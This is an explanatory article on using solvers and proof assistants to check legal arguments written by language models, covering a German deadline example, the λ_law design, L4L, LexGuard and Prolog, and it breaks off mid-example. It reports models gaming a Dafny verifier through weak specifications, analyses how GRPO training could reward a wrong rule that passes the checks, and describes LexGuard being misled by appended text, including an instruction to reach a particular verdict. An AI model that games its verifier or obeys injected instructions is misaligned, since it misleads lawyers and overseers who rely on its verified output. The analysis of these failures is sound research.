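# Can formal verification check legal arguments written by language models?

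## What does it mean to check a legal argument by formal proof?

Formal verification uses a machine to check that a stated conclusion or property follows from precisely written rules. The idea comes from computer science, and Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, dates it to the 1960s, when Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra developed logical methods for reasoning about programs. A proof covers every input that the model of the program allows, while a test covers only a sample. Mathematicians now use the same tools to check theorems. Language models have begun to write long legal arguments that read fluently whether or not the reasoning is valid, and some researchers want to apply the same kind of check to them. Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, adopt an approach from mathematics in which a language model proposes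 each step and a separate program accepts or rejects it.

### The parts of a legal argument

A brief to a court has a fairly standard set of parts. The facts are who did what, and when. The issue is the question the court has to answer on those facts. The rule is the general norm that governs the question, and it may come from a statute, a contract or earlier decisions. The application fits the facts to the rule's conditions. The writer also cites authorities (the statutes, judgments and commentaries that support the statement of the rule) and answers what the other side has said or is likely to say. A long brief contains many such units, one inside another, because applying one rule often raises an issue under another. For example, whether a contract still binds the parties may depend on whether one of them withdrew in time, and that may depend on when a letter arrived.

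The smallest unit is the legal syllogism. Its major premise states a rule, its minor premise places the facts under that rule, and its conclusion follows by modus ponens, the inference from "if A then B" and "A" to "B". Heydari and Leowald take this account from the legal theorist Robert Alexy, who calls it subsumption and distinguishes it from balancing, in which a judge weighs competing principles by degree.

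An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Take the argument "every contract is in writing; this agreement is not in writing; so this agreement is not a contract". This argument is valid but unsound, since the law of most countries enforces many oral contracts. A machine can establish validity from the form of the sentences alone, but it cannot use form alone to establish that a witness told the truth, that a cited judgment exists, or that a general word such as "vehicle" covers an electric scooter. Legal philosophers call this uncertainty about the borderline cases of general words "open texture".

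Written arguments also rely on unstated premises. Human readers fill these in without noticing, but a checking program rejects the argument until somebody writes them down.

### What the checking programs do

Validity has an equivalent definition that is easier for a computer to check. Let P be all the premises joined by "and", and let C be the conclusion. Then C follows from P exactly when "P and not C" cannot be satisfied, that is, when no assignment of values makes every premise true and the conclusion false.

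An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, such as the widely used Z3, is a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical formulas can all be true together. Heydari and Leowald illustrate its use with the rule that the tax a person owes is never negative. To prove the rule, a user has the solver search for an input that makes the computed tax negative. If the solver finds that no such input exists, the rule holds for all inputs. If it finds one, it returns that input as a counterexample, which is often more useful than the verdict alone. Heydari and Leowald note that Z3's procedures for the simpler kinds of arithmetic are sound in the sense that applies to checkers, meaning that they never accept what does not follow. On richer formulas, a solver may run out of time or return "unknown".

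If the premises contradict one another, no assignment satisfies P, so none satisfies "P and not C", and the test accepts every conclusion, including the opposite of the one wanted. This mistake is easy to make with briefs because lawyers plead in the alternative. A brief might argue that the letter arrived on Monday, or that if it arrived on Tuesday, the other side had agreed to an extension. Entering both versions of the facts as plain premises makes everything provable. A careful user therefore first uses the solver to check whether P alone can be satisfied.

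A proof assistant, by contrast, is a program in which people (or language models) write out a proof and the machine checks each step. Tan's smallest example in Lean, a proof assistant popular with mathematicians, assumes that a = b and proves that b = a. The user supplies the symmetry of equality, and Lean confirms that this proves the goal. For longer proofs, the user writes commands called tactics, which transform what remains to be proved until nothing is left. Lean then turns the proof into an explicit proof object, which the kernel, the small trusted part of the program, accepts or rejects. Because the kernel does the final check, an error in a tactic, or in the language model that suggested it, cannot make Lean accept a false theorem unless the kernel is faulty.

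Tan describes a trade-off between automated solvers and proof assistants. Solvers make proofs quicker to write but limit what one can express, while proof assistants allow a wider range of reasoning but take more work. A design can also combine both kinds of tool, as Heydari and Leowald's proposed kernel does by passing some of its checks to Z3. Anyone who relied on their design would have to trust Z3 as well.

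Neither kind of program works on ordinary legal prose. Someone must first produce a formalisation, a version of the text in a logic or programming language with exact meaning. When a language model does this, it is called autoformalisation. Few lawyers write logic, so autoformalisation makes formal checking seem practical, but the model can get the formalisation wrong.

### An example: withdrawal on the last evening

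Suppose a contract of sale governed by German law allows the buyer to withdraw within one month of receiving a certain notice from the seller. The notice reaches the buyer on Saturday 31 January 2026. Late in the evening of Monday 2 March, the buyer drops a written withdrawal into the seller's letterbox. Did the buyer withdraw in time?

The German Civil Code, in the English translation available from the Federal Ministry of Justice, contains the rules for counting. Under section 187(1), the day of the event that starts a period does not count, so the first day of this period is 1 February. Under section 188(2), a period of months that starts in this way ends on the expiry of the day in the last month whose number matches the day of the event, which here would be 31 February. If the last month has no such day, section 188(3) ends the period with the month, here on Saturday 28 February. Under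 section 193, if a person must make a declaration within a period and the last day is a Saturday, a Sunday or a public holiday, the next working day takes its place, here Monday 2 March. Under section 130(1), a declaration to an absent person takes effect when it reaches that person.

The buyer's argument, with its premises numbered, runs as follows.

1. The seller's notice reached the buyer on 31 January 2026.
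2. The contract gives the buyer one month from that event to withdraw.
3. A one-month period that starts with an event on 31 January 2026 ends on 28 February 2026 (sections 187 and 188).
4. 28 February 2026 is a Saturday and the next working day is Monday 2 March, so 2 March becomes the last day (section 193).
5. A declaration to an absent person takes effect when it reaches that person (section 130).
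6. A withdrawal is in time if it takes effect on or before the last day.
7. The buyer's declaration reached the seller on 2 March 2026.

Conclusion: the buyer withdrew in time.

Premise 6 does not appear in any of the four sections. It is the sort of assumption a brief would leave unstated, but it need not hold, because a contract could require only that the letter be posted within the month.

To put this into logic, number the days of 2026 from 1 January, so that 31 January is day 31, 28 February is day 59 and 2 March is day 61. Let *n* be the day of the notice, *d* the last day for withdrawing, *r* the day on which the declaration reached the seller, *e* the day on which it took effect, and T the statement "the withdrawal was in time". Two functions carry the counting rules:

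- *end*(day *k* of a month) = day min(*k*, *L*) of the following month, where *L* is the number of days in that following month;
- *shift*(*x*) = the first working day on or after *x*.

The argument is then short.

```
n = 31
d = shift(end(n))
e = r
if e ≤ d then T
r = 61
----------------
T
```

We can compute *d* mechanically. Since *end*(31) = 59 and *shift*(59) = 61, *d* is 61. We then test the argument by adding "not T" to the premises. If T is false, the fourth line requires *e* to be greater than *d*. But *e* equals *r*, which is also 61, so *e* is not greater than *d*. No assignment satisfies all the lines together, so the conclusion follows.

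The solver can also check whether the result holds if a premise changes. Premise 1 might be disputed, since a notice left on a Saturday may count as received only on the Monday. If the notice was received on Sunday 1 February, the month's period would end on Sunday 1 March, which section 193 moves to 2 March. If it was received on Monday 2 February, the period would end on 2 March without any adjustment. The solver can therefore prove that *d* = 61 for every *n* from 31 to 33, so the parties need not argue about which of the three days is right. This is a benefit of formalisation, since a lawyer working from a calendar could easily miss that all three days give the same result.

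Without the line *r* = 61, the solver finds an assignment that makes the remaining premises true and T false. One example is *r* = 62, which means the letter reached the seller on Tuesday 3 March. The proof of T therefore needs that line, which does not follow from the counting rules.

### The premise that the proof takes as given

The code does not define what it means for a declaration to "reach" someone. *Verhinderung des Zugangs verkörperter Willenserklärungen und Schadensersatzanspruch* (Gutzki, 2020), an article in a German journal for law students, traces the accepted definition to the legislative materials behind the code. Henssler and Sossna (2023), commenting on a case about e-mail, split the definition into two conditions: the declaration must have entered the recipient's sphere of control, and the recipient must have been able, in ordinary circumstances, to learn of it. A letter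 put in the seller's box at eleven at night meets the first condition at once, but it is harder to determine when it meets the second. Gutzki discusses nearly the same facts, a sale with a reserved right of withdrawal and a letter that the buyer drops into the box on a Tuesday evening, and concludes that the letter reached the seller on Wednesday afternoon. The withdrawal period in Gutzki's example ran until Wednesday evening, so the buyer withdrew in time, but in the example here the next day is too late.

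The Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Zugang einer Kündigungserklärung* (2019), a dismissal case from Germany's Federal Labour Court, shows how much judgement the second condition can require. An employer's staff put a dismissal letter into a worker's letterbox in a French village at about 13:25 on Friday 27 January 2017. The post there had been delivered by about 11:00. The worker had three weeks to sue from the day the letter reached him, and the deadline is easy to calculate once that day is settled. His claim arrived on Monday 20 February. If the letter reached him on the Friday, the three weeks ended on 17 February and he was late. If it reached him on the Saturday, they ended on Saturday 18 February, which the weekend rule extends to the Monday, and he was in time.

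The lower court had held that people can expect letterboxes to be emptied until 17:00, because working people check them when they come home. The Bundesarbeitsgericht set that judgment aside, holding that a letter in a box reaches the addressee when people would commonly expect the box to be emptied next, regardless of the addressee's personal habits, illness or absence. What people commonly expect is largely a question of fact and can differ between regions and change over the years. The lower court had relied on German employment statistics for a letterbox in Alsace, and its choice of 17:00 was arbitrary. The Bundesarbeitsgericht sent the case back for new findings, with the burden of proof on the employer, who would benefit from early receipt.

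The buyer in the example might answer that the last day runs until midnight, so a letter in the box before midnight must count. A leading commentary had similarly argued that a later date of receipt would unlawfully shorten the period. The court rejected this argument because section 188 fixes when a period ends and has no bearing on when a declaration reaches someone. The buyer's lawyer could still formalise the rejected view as "a letter that is in the box on day *x* reaches the addressee on day *x*". The solver would then derive *r* = 61 and then T through valid steps, but the argument would very probably be unsound.

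If the seller enters *r* = 62, the solver no longer derives T, but it does not derive "not T" either, because premise 6 states only that a withdrawal is in time *if* it takes effect by the last day. To prove that the buyer was late, the seller needs "if *and only if*". Lawyers rarely mark this difference in prose, but whoever formalises the argument has to choose one of the two.

### Three translations

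A proof about a legal dispute depends on translating the law and the facts into logic, and the finished proof back into prose. The checker guarantees that the conclusion follows from the translated law and facts, but not that any of the translations are accurate.

The law has to be formalised first, and even rules for counting days can be formalised wrongly. Heydari and Leowald use German deadlines as an example, and they summarise section 188(2) by writing that the period ends on the day corresponding to the day before the trigger. Unless "trigger" means the first day that counts, this makes a period that starts with an event one day too short. If a notice with a one-month period arrives on 10 March, the deadline is 10 April under the code and 9 April under the summary. If it arrives on 31 January, both give the last day of February, because February has neither a 30th nor a 31st. Heydari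 and Leowald would have the kernel prove that the deadline never falls before the trigger and that the weekend rule never moves it earlier, but both properties also hold under the mistaken reading. Worked examples from legal commentaries, which they also propose to use as tests, might well catch the error. They call the difference between the law and its formalisation the specification gap, and acknowledge that their architecture does not close it.

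Experience outside law suggests that the gap between a formal statement and its intended meaning deserves attention. Tan reports that a team of expert mathematicians needed a month to translate just the statement of one key theorem into Lean, not including its proof. Tan also trained language models to write programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and rewarded them when the verifier accepted a program. The reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but part of the gain came from programs that correctly passed the verifier by exploiting specifications too weak to capture the intended task.

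The outcome of the letterbox case depends on how the facts are translated into logic. A witness can report that the buyer put the letter in the box late on Monday evening, but "*r* = 61" is a legal classification of that report, and whoever writes it down, lawyer or language model, has already decided the disputed point.

The last step is to write the explanation that a client or a judge will read. In Heydari and Leowald's design, a language model writes it after the kernel has finished, so a mistake in it cannot change the verified result but can still mislead the reader. For example, the solver proved that the buyer withdrew in time *if* the declaration reached the seller on 2 March. A memorandum reporting a formal proof that the buyer withdrew in time would leave out that condition, which is the one point the seller disputes.

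## How would a proof-backed legal argument be produced, and what would the proof guarantee?

Heydari and Leowald set out a design for getting from the statute to the finished memorandum. They borrow an approach from mathematics, which they sum up as "LLM proposes, verifier disposes", where LLM stands for large language model. They want the system to find a correct argument for any legal question that has a determinate answer, and to mark contested points that the law does not settle. A lawyer reviewing the output should be able to see which rule the system applied at each step, to which facts and with what result.

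Heydari and Leowald's design is so far a plan, which they present as a theoretical foundation. They report no benchmark of it and give no evidence that a working version would outperform existing legal AI.

### From the statute to the memorandum

The design has three layers. In the first, a language model translates statutes, regulations and precedents into a formal language called λ_law, which extends Catala, a programming language for legislation, with types for obligation, permission and prohibition and operators for calculating with dates. The basic unit of λ_law is a rule with exceptions. If exactly one exception applies, the program returns that exception's result. If none applies, it returns the rule's ordinary result when the rule's own condition holds and reports a gap when it doesn't. If two exceptions apply, it reports a conflict, which a lawyer can treat as a sign that the statute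 is ambiguous.

The German rules on periods fit this pattern. Ordinarily, the day of the triggering event does not count. As an exception, when a period starts on a named date, that date counts. The kernel can prove that, for every input, exactly one of these two ways of counting applies.

The second layer, the kernel, first checks types, rejecting any operation on the wrong kind of object, such as adding a date to a sum of money. Heydari and Leowald hope that types will also catch the mistake lawyers make when they cite a case about remedies for a point about jurisdiction. That would work only if somebody had already labelled each case by the points it decides. The kernel then checks that every input leads to exactly one result. Finally, it passes constraints, such as "the tax owed is never negative", to the solver Z3. When a check fails, the language model receives the error and tries again.

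In the third layer, a language model writes the explanation from a proof trace. Each entry in the trace links a short explanation to a provision or precedent and to a value the kernel has verified. In the letterbox case, one entry would link section 193 of the German Civil Code to the value "2 March 2026".

Heydari and Leowald are not quite consistent about how much the kernel does. They write in their description of the first layer that the kernel verifies the correctness of the translation, but they admit elsewhere that the specification gap remains. They are right that it remains, because the kernel receives only the formal program, not the text of the statute.

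### What the proof would guarantee

Heydari and Leowald promise different guarantees for different parts of the law. For deadlines, taxes, eligibility rules and cross-references, the system would prove that the computed result follows from the formalised rules. They argue that this matters in practice because, according to a 2019 bulletin for Oregon lawyers, missed deadlines account for 28% of malpractice claims. Calculating deadlines correctly would probably prevent only some of these claims, since a lawyer can also miss a deadline by forgetting it or by never learning of the event that triggered it.

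Where the law calls for judgement, the proposed check is structural. It would confirm that the argument addresses every required step in order and links the steps validly, but the premises would stay open to dispute. For example, European courts ask whether a restriction of rights has a legitimate aim, is suitable and necessary for that aim, and is proportionate overall. A structural check would catch a memorandum that skips the question of necessity, which a reader might miss if the writing is fluent.

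Heydari and Leowald would like to extend the check to precedent, so that the system confirms that a cited case exists, that the argument faithfully reports its ratio decidendi (the reasoning on which the decision rests), and that the analogy with the present case is well formed. A database can confirm that a case exists, and a simple text comparison can confirm a quotation. Checking the ratio is harder because lawyers often disagree about which passage of a judgment contains it, and nothing in the proposed kernel would settle that. The paper leaves this extension to future work in one place, but in its example about economic sanctions the kernel already performs the extended check.

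### The *Lopez* factors as a program

Their most detailed example of a structural check comes from US constitutional law. The Commerce Clause gives Congress power to regulate commerce among the states. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on guns near schools went beyond that power. As Heydari and Leowald summarise the doctrine, Congress may regulate the channels of interstate commerce (category 1), its instrumentalities and the persons or things in it (category 2), and activities that substantially affect it (category 3). For category 3, the language model marks each of five factors "supports", "opposes" or "neutral" and must give a written reason. The last column below shows how a model might mark the factors for the school gun ban if it followed the majority in *Lopez*.

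| Factor | Question | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | Is the activity economic in nature? | opposes |
| F2 | Does the statute have a jurisdictional hook, wording that ties the offence to movement between states? | opposes |
| F3 | Did Congress make express findings about the effect on interstate commerce? | neutral |
| F4 | Is the causal link to interstate commerce too attenuated? | opposes |
| F5 | Does the law enter a field traditionally left to the states? | opposes |

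The program treats category 3 as the ordinary rule and categories 1 and 2 as exceptions that end the analysis before it reaches the factors. The kernel then requires an entry for each of the five factors. It also requires the entries to be in the right order, so that the other factors cannot justify the statute if the activity is not economic. Finally, it does not allow F2 to be marked "supports", because a statute with a jurisdictional hook should already have passed under category 2.

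These checks would catch real mistakes. The kernel would reject a memorandum that omitted the congressional findings, and one that classified the activity as non-economic but upheld the statute because the findings were extensive.

The model supplies the entries. In *Lopez*, the government argued that guns in schools lead to violent crime and poorer education, both of which harm the national economy. Five justices found this chain of reasoning too long, and four dissented. A model could mark F4 either way and give a respectable reason, and the kernel would accept both versions. A "yes" to F1, F2 or F3 favours Congress, but a "yes" to F4 or F5 counts against it. A model that treated "supports" as "yes" would therefore get F4 and F5 backwards, and the program would still type-check.

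The rules for ordering and weighing the factors are also open to dispute. The program gives F1 a veto. But in *United States v. Morrison* (2000), the Supreme Court said that it did not need to adopt a categorical rule against adding up the effects of non-economic activity. It also noted that it had so far upheld Commerce Clause regulation of intrastate activity only where the activity was economic. A lawyer defending a federal statute could therefore argue that F1 weighs heavily without being decisive. The kernel would reject this argument as badly structured, even though the lawyer is disagreeing with the program about the law.

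The treatment of F2 has a similar problem. It counts "supports" as an error, so a hook can never help a statute within category 3. But the Court in *Lopez* discussed the missing hook under category 3, as something that could have ensured a link to commerce in each prosecution. On that reading, a hook can help a statute within category 3.

Exceptions cause trouble too. A law about goods stolen from interstate trains might fall under both category 1 and category 2. By the definition of λ_law, two exceptions that apply at once produce a conflict, even if both lead to the same answer, as they do here. A programmer could avoid this by ranking one category above the other, but would have to notice the problem first.

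Finally, Heydari and Leowald do not say how to combine the factors when the activity is economic but the other factors are mixed. Suppose F1 is "supports", F2 and F3 are "neutral", and F4 and F5 are "opposes". A program that counts entries would strike the statute down and one that follows F1 alone would uphold it, yet both could satisfy the three properties.

Much of this objection can be answered, because a formalisation puts the veto for F1 in a line of code that an opponent can find and attack, whereas a lawyer writing a prose brief may treat F1 as a veto without saying so. Heydari and Leowald also expect precedent to settle more of these questions over time. But a user who sees only the verdict "structure verified" will not learn that a lawyer could also defend other structures.

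### L4L: a prosecutor, a defence lawyer and a solver

Researchers in Singapore and Australia have built a similar working system for Chinese criminal law. *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, L4L (called L4M in its first version). Language models first turn each article of the criminal code into rules. A rule has a condition for the article as a whole, conditions for each clause (such as a minimum quantity of drugs) and a range of penalties.

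Two language-model agents then read the same account of a case. One is instructed to maximise the chance of conviction and the other the chance of acquittal. Each returns a list of facts and a list of articles that may apply. Another model converts these into formulas for Z3. If the formulas contradict one another, Z3 returns an "unsat core", a minimal set of formulas that cannot all be true. The model traces these formulas back to the text so that the responsible agent can revise or drop them. The system allows up to three rounds of this. A final "judge" model writes the verdict, the sentence and the reasons.

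Chen and colleagues illustrate the process with a man who sold two grams of methamphetamine and six tablets for 1,000 yuan. The prosecution agent cited the article on repeat offenders, and the defence agent cited the one on confession. The solver kept both, along with the article on drug trafficking. It then tested the trafficking clauses, starting with the harshest, and selected the one for small quantities without serious circumstances, which allows up to three years in prison. The judge model chose two years and a fine of 10,000 yuan, while the real court had imposed one year and two months and a fine of 11,000 yuan. The solver's check does not distinguish between the two prison terms because both fall within the range.

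The solver picks the first clause that is consistent with the extracted facts, which is weaker than proving that the clause must apply. If the facts left out the weight of the drugs, Z3 could assign a large weight, and the harshest clause would pass. Chen and colleagues guard against such gaps by giving every field a default value, but a default can decide a legal point by itself. In the drug trafficking rules, for example, the system treats a defendant as an adult unless the facts state an age.

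For the main test, the researchers sampled cases from LeCaRDv2, a collection of Chinese criminal judgments, and compared the system's output with the articles and sentences in the judgments. "Specific" provisions define offences, while "general" provisions cover matters such as confession and recidivism. Precision is the share of predicted articles that were correct, and recall is the share of correct articles that the system found. L4L used GPT-5.2 throughout, so the fairest comparison is with GPT-5.2 alone. The last row comes from a separate test on synthetic cases, where the researchers altered the facts and measured how many of the affected articles each system identified.

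| Measure | GPT-5.2 alone | L4L |
|---|---|---|
| Specific provisions: precision | 70.7% | 81.0% |
| Specific provisions: recall | 81.1% | 77.1% |
| General provisions: precision | 23.5% | 34.0% |
| General provisions: recall | 46.3% | 46.0% |
| Average sentencing error | 8.8 months | 8.3 months |
| Articles identified after a change of facts | 59.6% | 62.6% |

The solver filters out many articles that do not apply, but also a few that do. Even after this filtering, about two thirds of the general provisions that L4L predicts are wrong. Sentencing predictions improve by about half a month. Each case costs about eight US cents and takes a little under two minutes.

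Chen and colleagues also removed the components one at a time. Without formal reasoning, the F1 score for specific provisions (a combined measure of precision and recall) fell from 79.0% to 61.0%, and the sentencing error rose to 20.9 months. They take this as evidence that the solver is essential, but GPT-5.2 alone scored 75.5% with an error of 8.8 months, so the system without its solver did much worse than the plain model. Much of the solver's apparent contribution is correcting errors that the other components introduce. This bears on Heydari and Leowald's claim that the specification gap is a strictly smaller problem than those facing unverified systems. Unverified systems must also interpret the rule correctly, but they don't have to break a case into fields and formulas, which can introduce further errors.

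Chen and colleagues also measured how often the judge model followed the solver's results in the last step, from the proof to the written verdict. On LeCaRDv2 it did so in 94.6% of cases, so in roughly one case in twenty the final output departed from what the solver had established.

### LexGuard: which changes should matter?

A system may answer correctly on one set of facts by luck. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) therefore alters cases and tests whether a system changes its answer when the law requires it and keeps its answer otherwise. These tests are the paper's new evidence. Its system, LexGuard, closely resembles L4L, and the two systems' accuracy and cost tables contain the same figures, so LexGuard's tables are not a second confirmation of L4L's results.

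LexGuard represents each clause as a logical implication that sets a sentencing range when the article's condition and the clause's condition both hold. In a simplified example, an intentional act that causes minor harm carries a sentence of up to 36 months, and one with serious consequences carries more than 36 and up to 120 months. If two clauses apply, the more specific one prevails, meaning the one whose condition implies the other's but not the reverse. Before using the rules, the system checks them for syntax errors, contradictions and excessive breadth, and tests them on cases with known outcomes.

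The formal rules contain no variables for a defendant's gender, wealth or other irrelevant traits, so two cases that differ only in such traits must trigger the same clauses. This guarantee helps protect against bias, but it applies only after a language model has extracted the facts.

To test changes that should matter, Chen and colleagues built 8,000 pairs of short criminal cases. In one pair about bribery, the altered version adds an intermediary, a benefit and a surrender to the police, and the surrender makes another article of the code apply. After such changes, LexGuard named exactly the right set of articles 77.0% of the time, compared with 69.1% for GPT-5.2 alone. LexGuard did even better at telling similar offences apart, such as theft and fraud. When at least one article from a group of similar ones applied, it chose exactly the right ones in 88.7% of cases, compared with 58.6%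 for GPT-5.2 alone. But the altered cases average only 135 Chinese characters, compared with 889 for the real judgments in LeCaRDv2, and longer accounts give a model more chances to extract the wrong facts.

To test changes that should not matter, Chen and colleagues appended misleading text to the case, such as an irrelevant expert opinion, an inapplicable statute or an instruction to reach a particular verdict. LexGuard kept its prediction in 26.0% of cases and GPT-5.2 alone in 5.7%. The added text turned 49.9% of LexGuard's correct answers wrong and 56.3% of GPT-5.2's. LexGuard was right both before and after the attack in 15.7% of cases, and GPT-5.2 in 0.8%. These figures imply that LexGuard was right in about 31% of cases before any attack and GPT-5.2 in only about 2%, so the 49.9% and 56.3% cover very different groups of cases.

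LexGuard is clearly better than the model it uses, but losing half of its correct answers to an attack is still a serious weakness. The language model processes the misleading text before the solver runs, and if the text leads it to extract the wrong facts, the solver reasons correctly from those wrong facts.

Both systems cover only statutes, and Chen and colleagues leave case law and open-textured rules to future work. The findings from both systems are therefore relevant to the proposal to compute results from formalised rules, but they do not test the kind of structural checks that Heydari and Leowald propose for *Lopez*.

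### Luminance's analysis of a share offering

Companies have also begun to market the idea. In November 2026 Luminance, which sells software for analysing contracts, announced a beta of a product called Formal Verification. AI translates a contract's provisions into a formal model and helps write the proofs, and Lean checks that each step follows. The results link back to the source clauses so lawyers can inspect the assumptions.

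As a demonstration, Luminance analysed the AI developer Anthropic's S-1, the registration statement a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes Anthropic's unusual structure. An independent Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes the directors who fill most of the board's seats. The seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Employees receive a separate class of shares, Class E, with votes on limited matters.

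According to Luminance, the Trust elects four of the seven board members, but it cannot choose one of those four alone. To change that director, it needs a committee to agree or, once the company has issued Class E shares, employees to approve. The Trust can thus fill only three seats by itself, one short of a majority. Luminance concludes that employees can hold a decisive vote on certain appointments. It says the analysis took about ten minutes and cost about $20 in tokens.

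Few people will read a 400-page filing with this question in mind, and a prover is better at ruling out every route to a majority that the model allows. It is less clear whether the demonstration found anything that a careful reader would miss. The blogger thezvi also concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a general commentary on the filing.

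Luminance acknowledges in its notes that the proofs confirm only the consequences of the rules as modelled. It lists simplifications in how the model treats employee shares, the founders' personal shares, a rule for when the founders split, a three-year time limit and the special board seat. The employee shares and the special seat are central to the findings that Luminance advertises. If the model omits a condition on either, a statement proven about the model could be false of Anthropic itself. Luminance reports no error rate and no comparison with lawyers' own analysis, so the announcement describes what the product is meant to do but does not establish how reliable it is.

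### Training a model on the verifier's verdict

Heydari and Leowald also want to use the kernel to train the language model. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, receives a reward for each and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that scored well. Law has lacked a cheap and reliable source of these rewards, because human ratings are expensive and a model can learn to get high ratings without improving its work. They argue that the kernel provides "a perfect reward signal".

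They would use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. For each legal text, the model writes several candidate programs. A program earns full marks if it type-checks and passes a suite of tests, partial credit if it type-checks but fails its assertions, and nothing if it does not type-check. GRPO then compares each reward *r* with the others in its group:

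advantage = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes the model more likely to write that kind of program, and a negative one makes it less likely.

A sound, deterministic verifier never certifies an output that fails its checks, so training cannot reward such an output. This is the argument that the reward cannot be gamed. But the checks concern the program's types, assertions and tests, so a program can pass all of them and still encode the wrong rule.

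One misreading of section 188(2) of the German Civil Code ends most one-month periods a day too early, yet satisfies both properties that the kernel would prove about deadlines. If the test suite contained only the textbook case of a period starting on 31 January, the misreading would pass, because it happens to give the right date there. In a group made up of a correct program, the misreading, a program that type-checks but fails an assertion, and a program that does not type-check, the rewards would be 1, 1, 0.5 and 0. The advantages would then be about +0.90, +0.90, −0.30 and −1.51, so training would encourage the misreading as strongly as the correct rule.

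The comparison with mathematics is of limited help here because a model proving theorems in Lean is normally given a fixed theorem and only has to find a proof. In the legal design, the model also writes the rules, so it can change what the kernel has to check. Tan's experiment with Dafny showed this kind of failure in practice, when a model earned rewards by exploiting weak specifications.

Heydari and Leowald's tests from legal commentaries are a strong answer for simple arithmetic, since a single example with a period starting on 10 March would expose the misreading. They would also use concolic execution, which explores a program's branches systematically, to generate hundreds of thousands of inputs. This can find inputs that lead to a conflict or to no result, but somebody still has to supply the right date to find a wrong one. Commentaries can also be wrong about contested law. Before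 the Federal Labour Court's decision in the French letterbox case, a test based on the leading commentary would have trained the model towards the view that the court later rejected.

Heydari and Leowald would also score each program with a round-trip check, translating it back into ordinary language and comparing the result with the statute. This could catch misreadings that the tests miss. But another language model would presumably make the comparison during training, and they call rewards from a second model noisy and gameable. To limit that risk, they make the reward positive or negative based only on the kernel's verdict and use the round-trip score only to adjust its size. This also weakens the check, because a program that passes the kernel but misstates the statute still earns a positive reward. If the other candidates in its group fail, GRPO will strongly reinforce that program.

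Expert review is the remaining safeguard. Heydari and Leowald would print the code next to the statute so that lawyers can compare them paragraph by paragraph. They would also send experts the groups in which some candidates pass and others fail, or in which the model is uncertain. Groups in which every candidate passes would drop out of training. If the model confidently misreads a provision the same way every time and the tests don't expose the error, every candidate passes and no expert receives the case. A lawyer could still find the error by reading the code against the statute, but Heydari and Leowald expect expert time to be the scarcest resource.

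## How much law has been written as code, and at what cost?

People were translating statutes into logic by hand decades before language models could attempt it. Their projects show how much expert time the work takes and which kinds of law are suited to it.

### The British Nationality Act in Prolog

In 1983, researchers at Imperial College London translated most of the British Nationality Act 1981 into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. They chose the Act partly because it was fairly self-contained and so new that no case law existed on it (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986, *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*). Fariba Sadri, then a student, did the translation in two months without expert legal help. It covers about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in roughly 500 rules. The parts she left out mostly amend other acts, create offences or give discretion to the Secretary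 of State.

Each rule has one conclusion and any number of conditions. In simplified form, the main rule on citizenship by birth is:

```
x becomes a citizen on date y
  if x was born in the UK on date y
  and y is 1 January 1983 or later
  and a parent of x was a citizen or settled in the UK on date y
```

Prolog answers a query by working backwards from the conclusion. In the published example, the user asks whether Peter was a citizen on 16 January 1984. The program looks for a rule that would make him a citizen and tries to establish each condition from other rules or stored facts, prompting the user when it can't. The user enters that Peter was born in the UK on 3 May 1983 and that William is his father. The result now depends on William's status, so the program prompts the user for when and where William was born and whether he had the right to live in the UK under an earlier immigration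 act. After a few more answers, it derives that Peter was a citizen. The user can type "why" to see the rule behind a question and "how" to see the steps behind a result.

Some of the Act's conditions are vague, such as being of good character. The program assumes such a condition holds and attaches it to the answer, so a person is a citizen *if* he is of good character. *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)*, an assessment by COHUBICOL, a European research project on computational law, objects that only courts and tribunals can settle the meaning of such terms with authority. A user who decides the point alone may get an answer that a court would reject. The assessment also criticises the program for treating the Act in isolation from other legislation and case law. Sergot and colleagues concede much of this. They present the program as an experiment in applying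 rules mechanically, and tested it on only a limited number of real and imaginary people.

Negation caused a more technical problem. Prolog treats "not A" as true whenever it fails to prove A. This works well for exceptions, since a rule normally stands unless someone can show that an exception applies. But as Robert Kowalski, one of the researchers, notes in a later paper, *The Treatment*, this method also turns every "if" in a definition into "if and only if", whether or not anyone intended it. In the German letterbox example, an SMT solver could not derive that the withdrawal was in time and left the question open, whereas Prolog would have answered that it was late.

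The Act's rule on abandoned babies shows how this can go wrong. The law presumes that a newborn found abandoned in the UK was born there to a qualifying parent, unless someone shows otherwise. If the parents are unknown, Prolog fails to prove that either qualifies. A naive translation would treat that failure as proof that neither does and refuse the baby citizenship, which is the opposite of what the Act provides. Sergot and colleagues avoided this by having the program ask the user for negative facts about the parents, a solution they call not entirely satisfactory.

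Sadri also had to rewrite finished rules when she reached later sections of the Act. Under the Act, a man counts as the father only of his legitimate children, but a child can become legitimate when the parents marry. Legal parenthood can therefore begin after the child is born, so every rule that mentioned a parent needed a date added. Sergot and colleagues write that once they had hundreds of rules, it was largely a matter of luck whether a change was easy to make.

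### How Catala handles rules and exceptions

Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) designed Catala, a programming language that follows the way legislators draft, with the general rule first and the exceptions later. The programmer copies each paragraph of the statute into the file and writes its code directly underneath, so that a lawyer can compare the two.

λ_law borrows its basic unit, a rule with exceptions, from Catala. This unit is called a default expression and is written ⟨e₁, …, eₙ | j :- c⟩, where c is the general rule's result, j is the condition for it, and e₁ to eₙ are the exceptions. Each exception can itself be a default expression, which evaluates to empty if its condition is false.

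Section 121 of the US tax code makes a good example. It lets people who sell their main home keep part of the gain free of income tax. The usual maximum is $250,000, but some married couples and surviving spouses can exclude $500,000. A simplified version of the limit could look like this:

```
limit = ⟨e1, e2 | j :- $250,000⟩

j  = the seller owned and lived in the home for at least
     two of the five years before the sale
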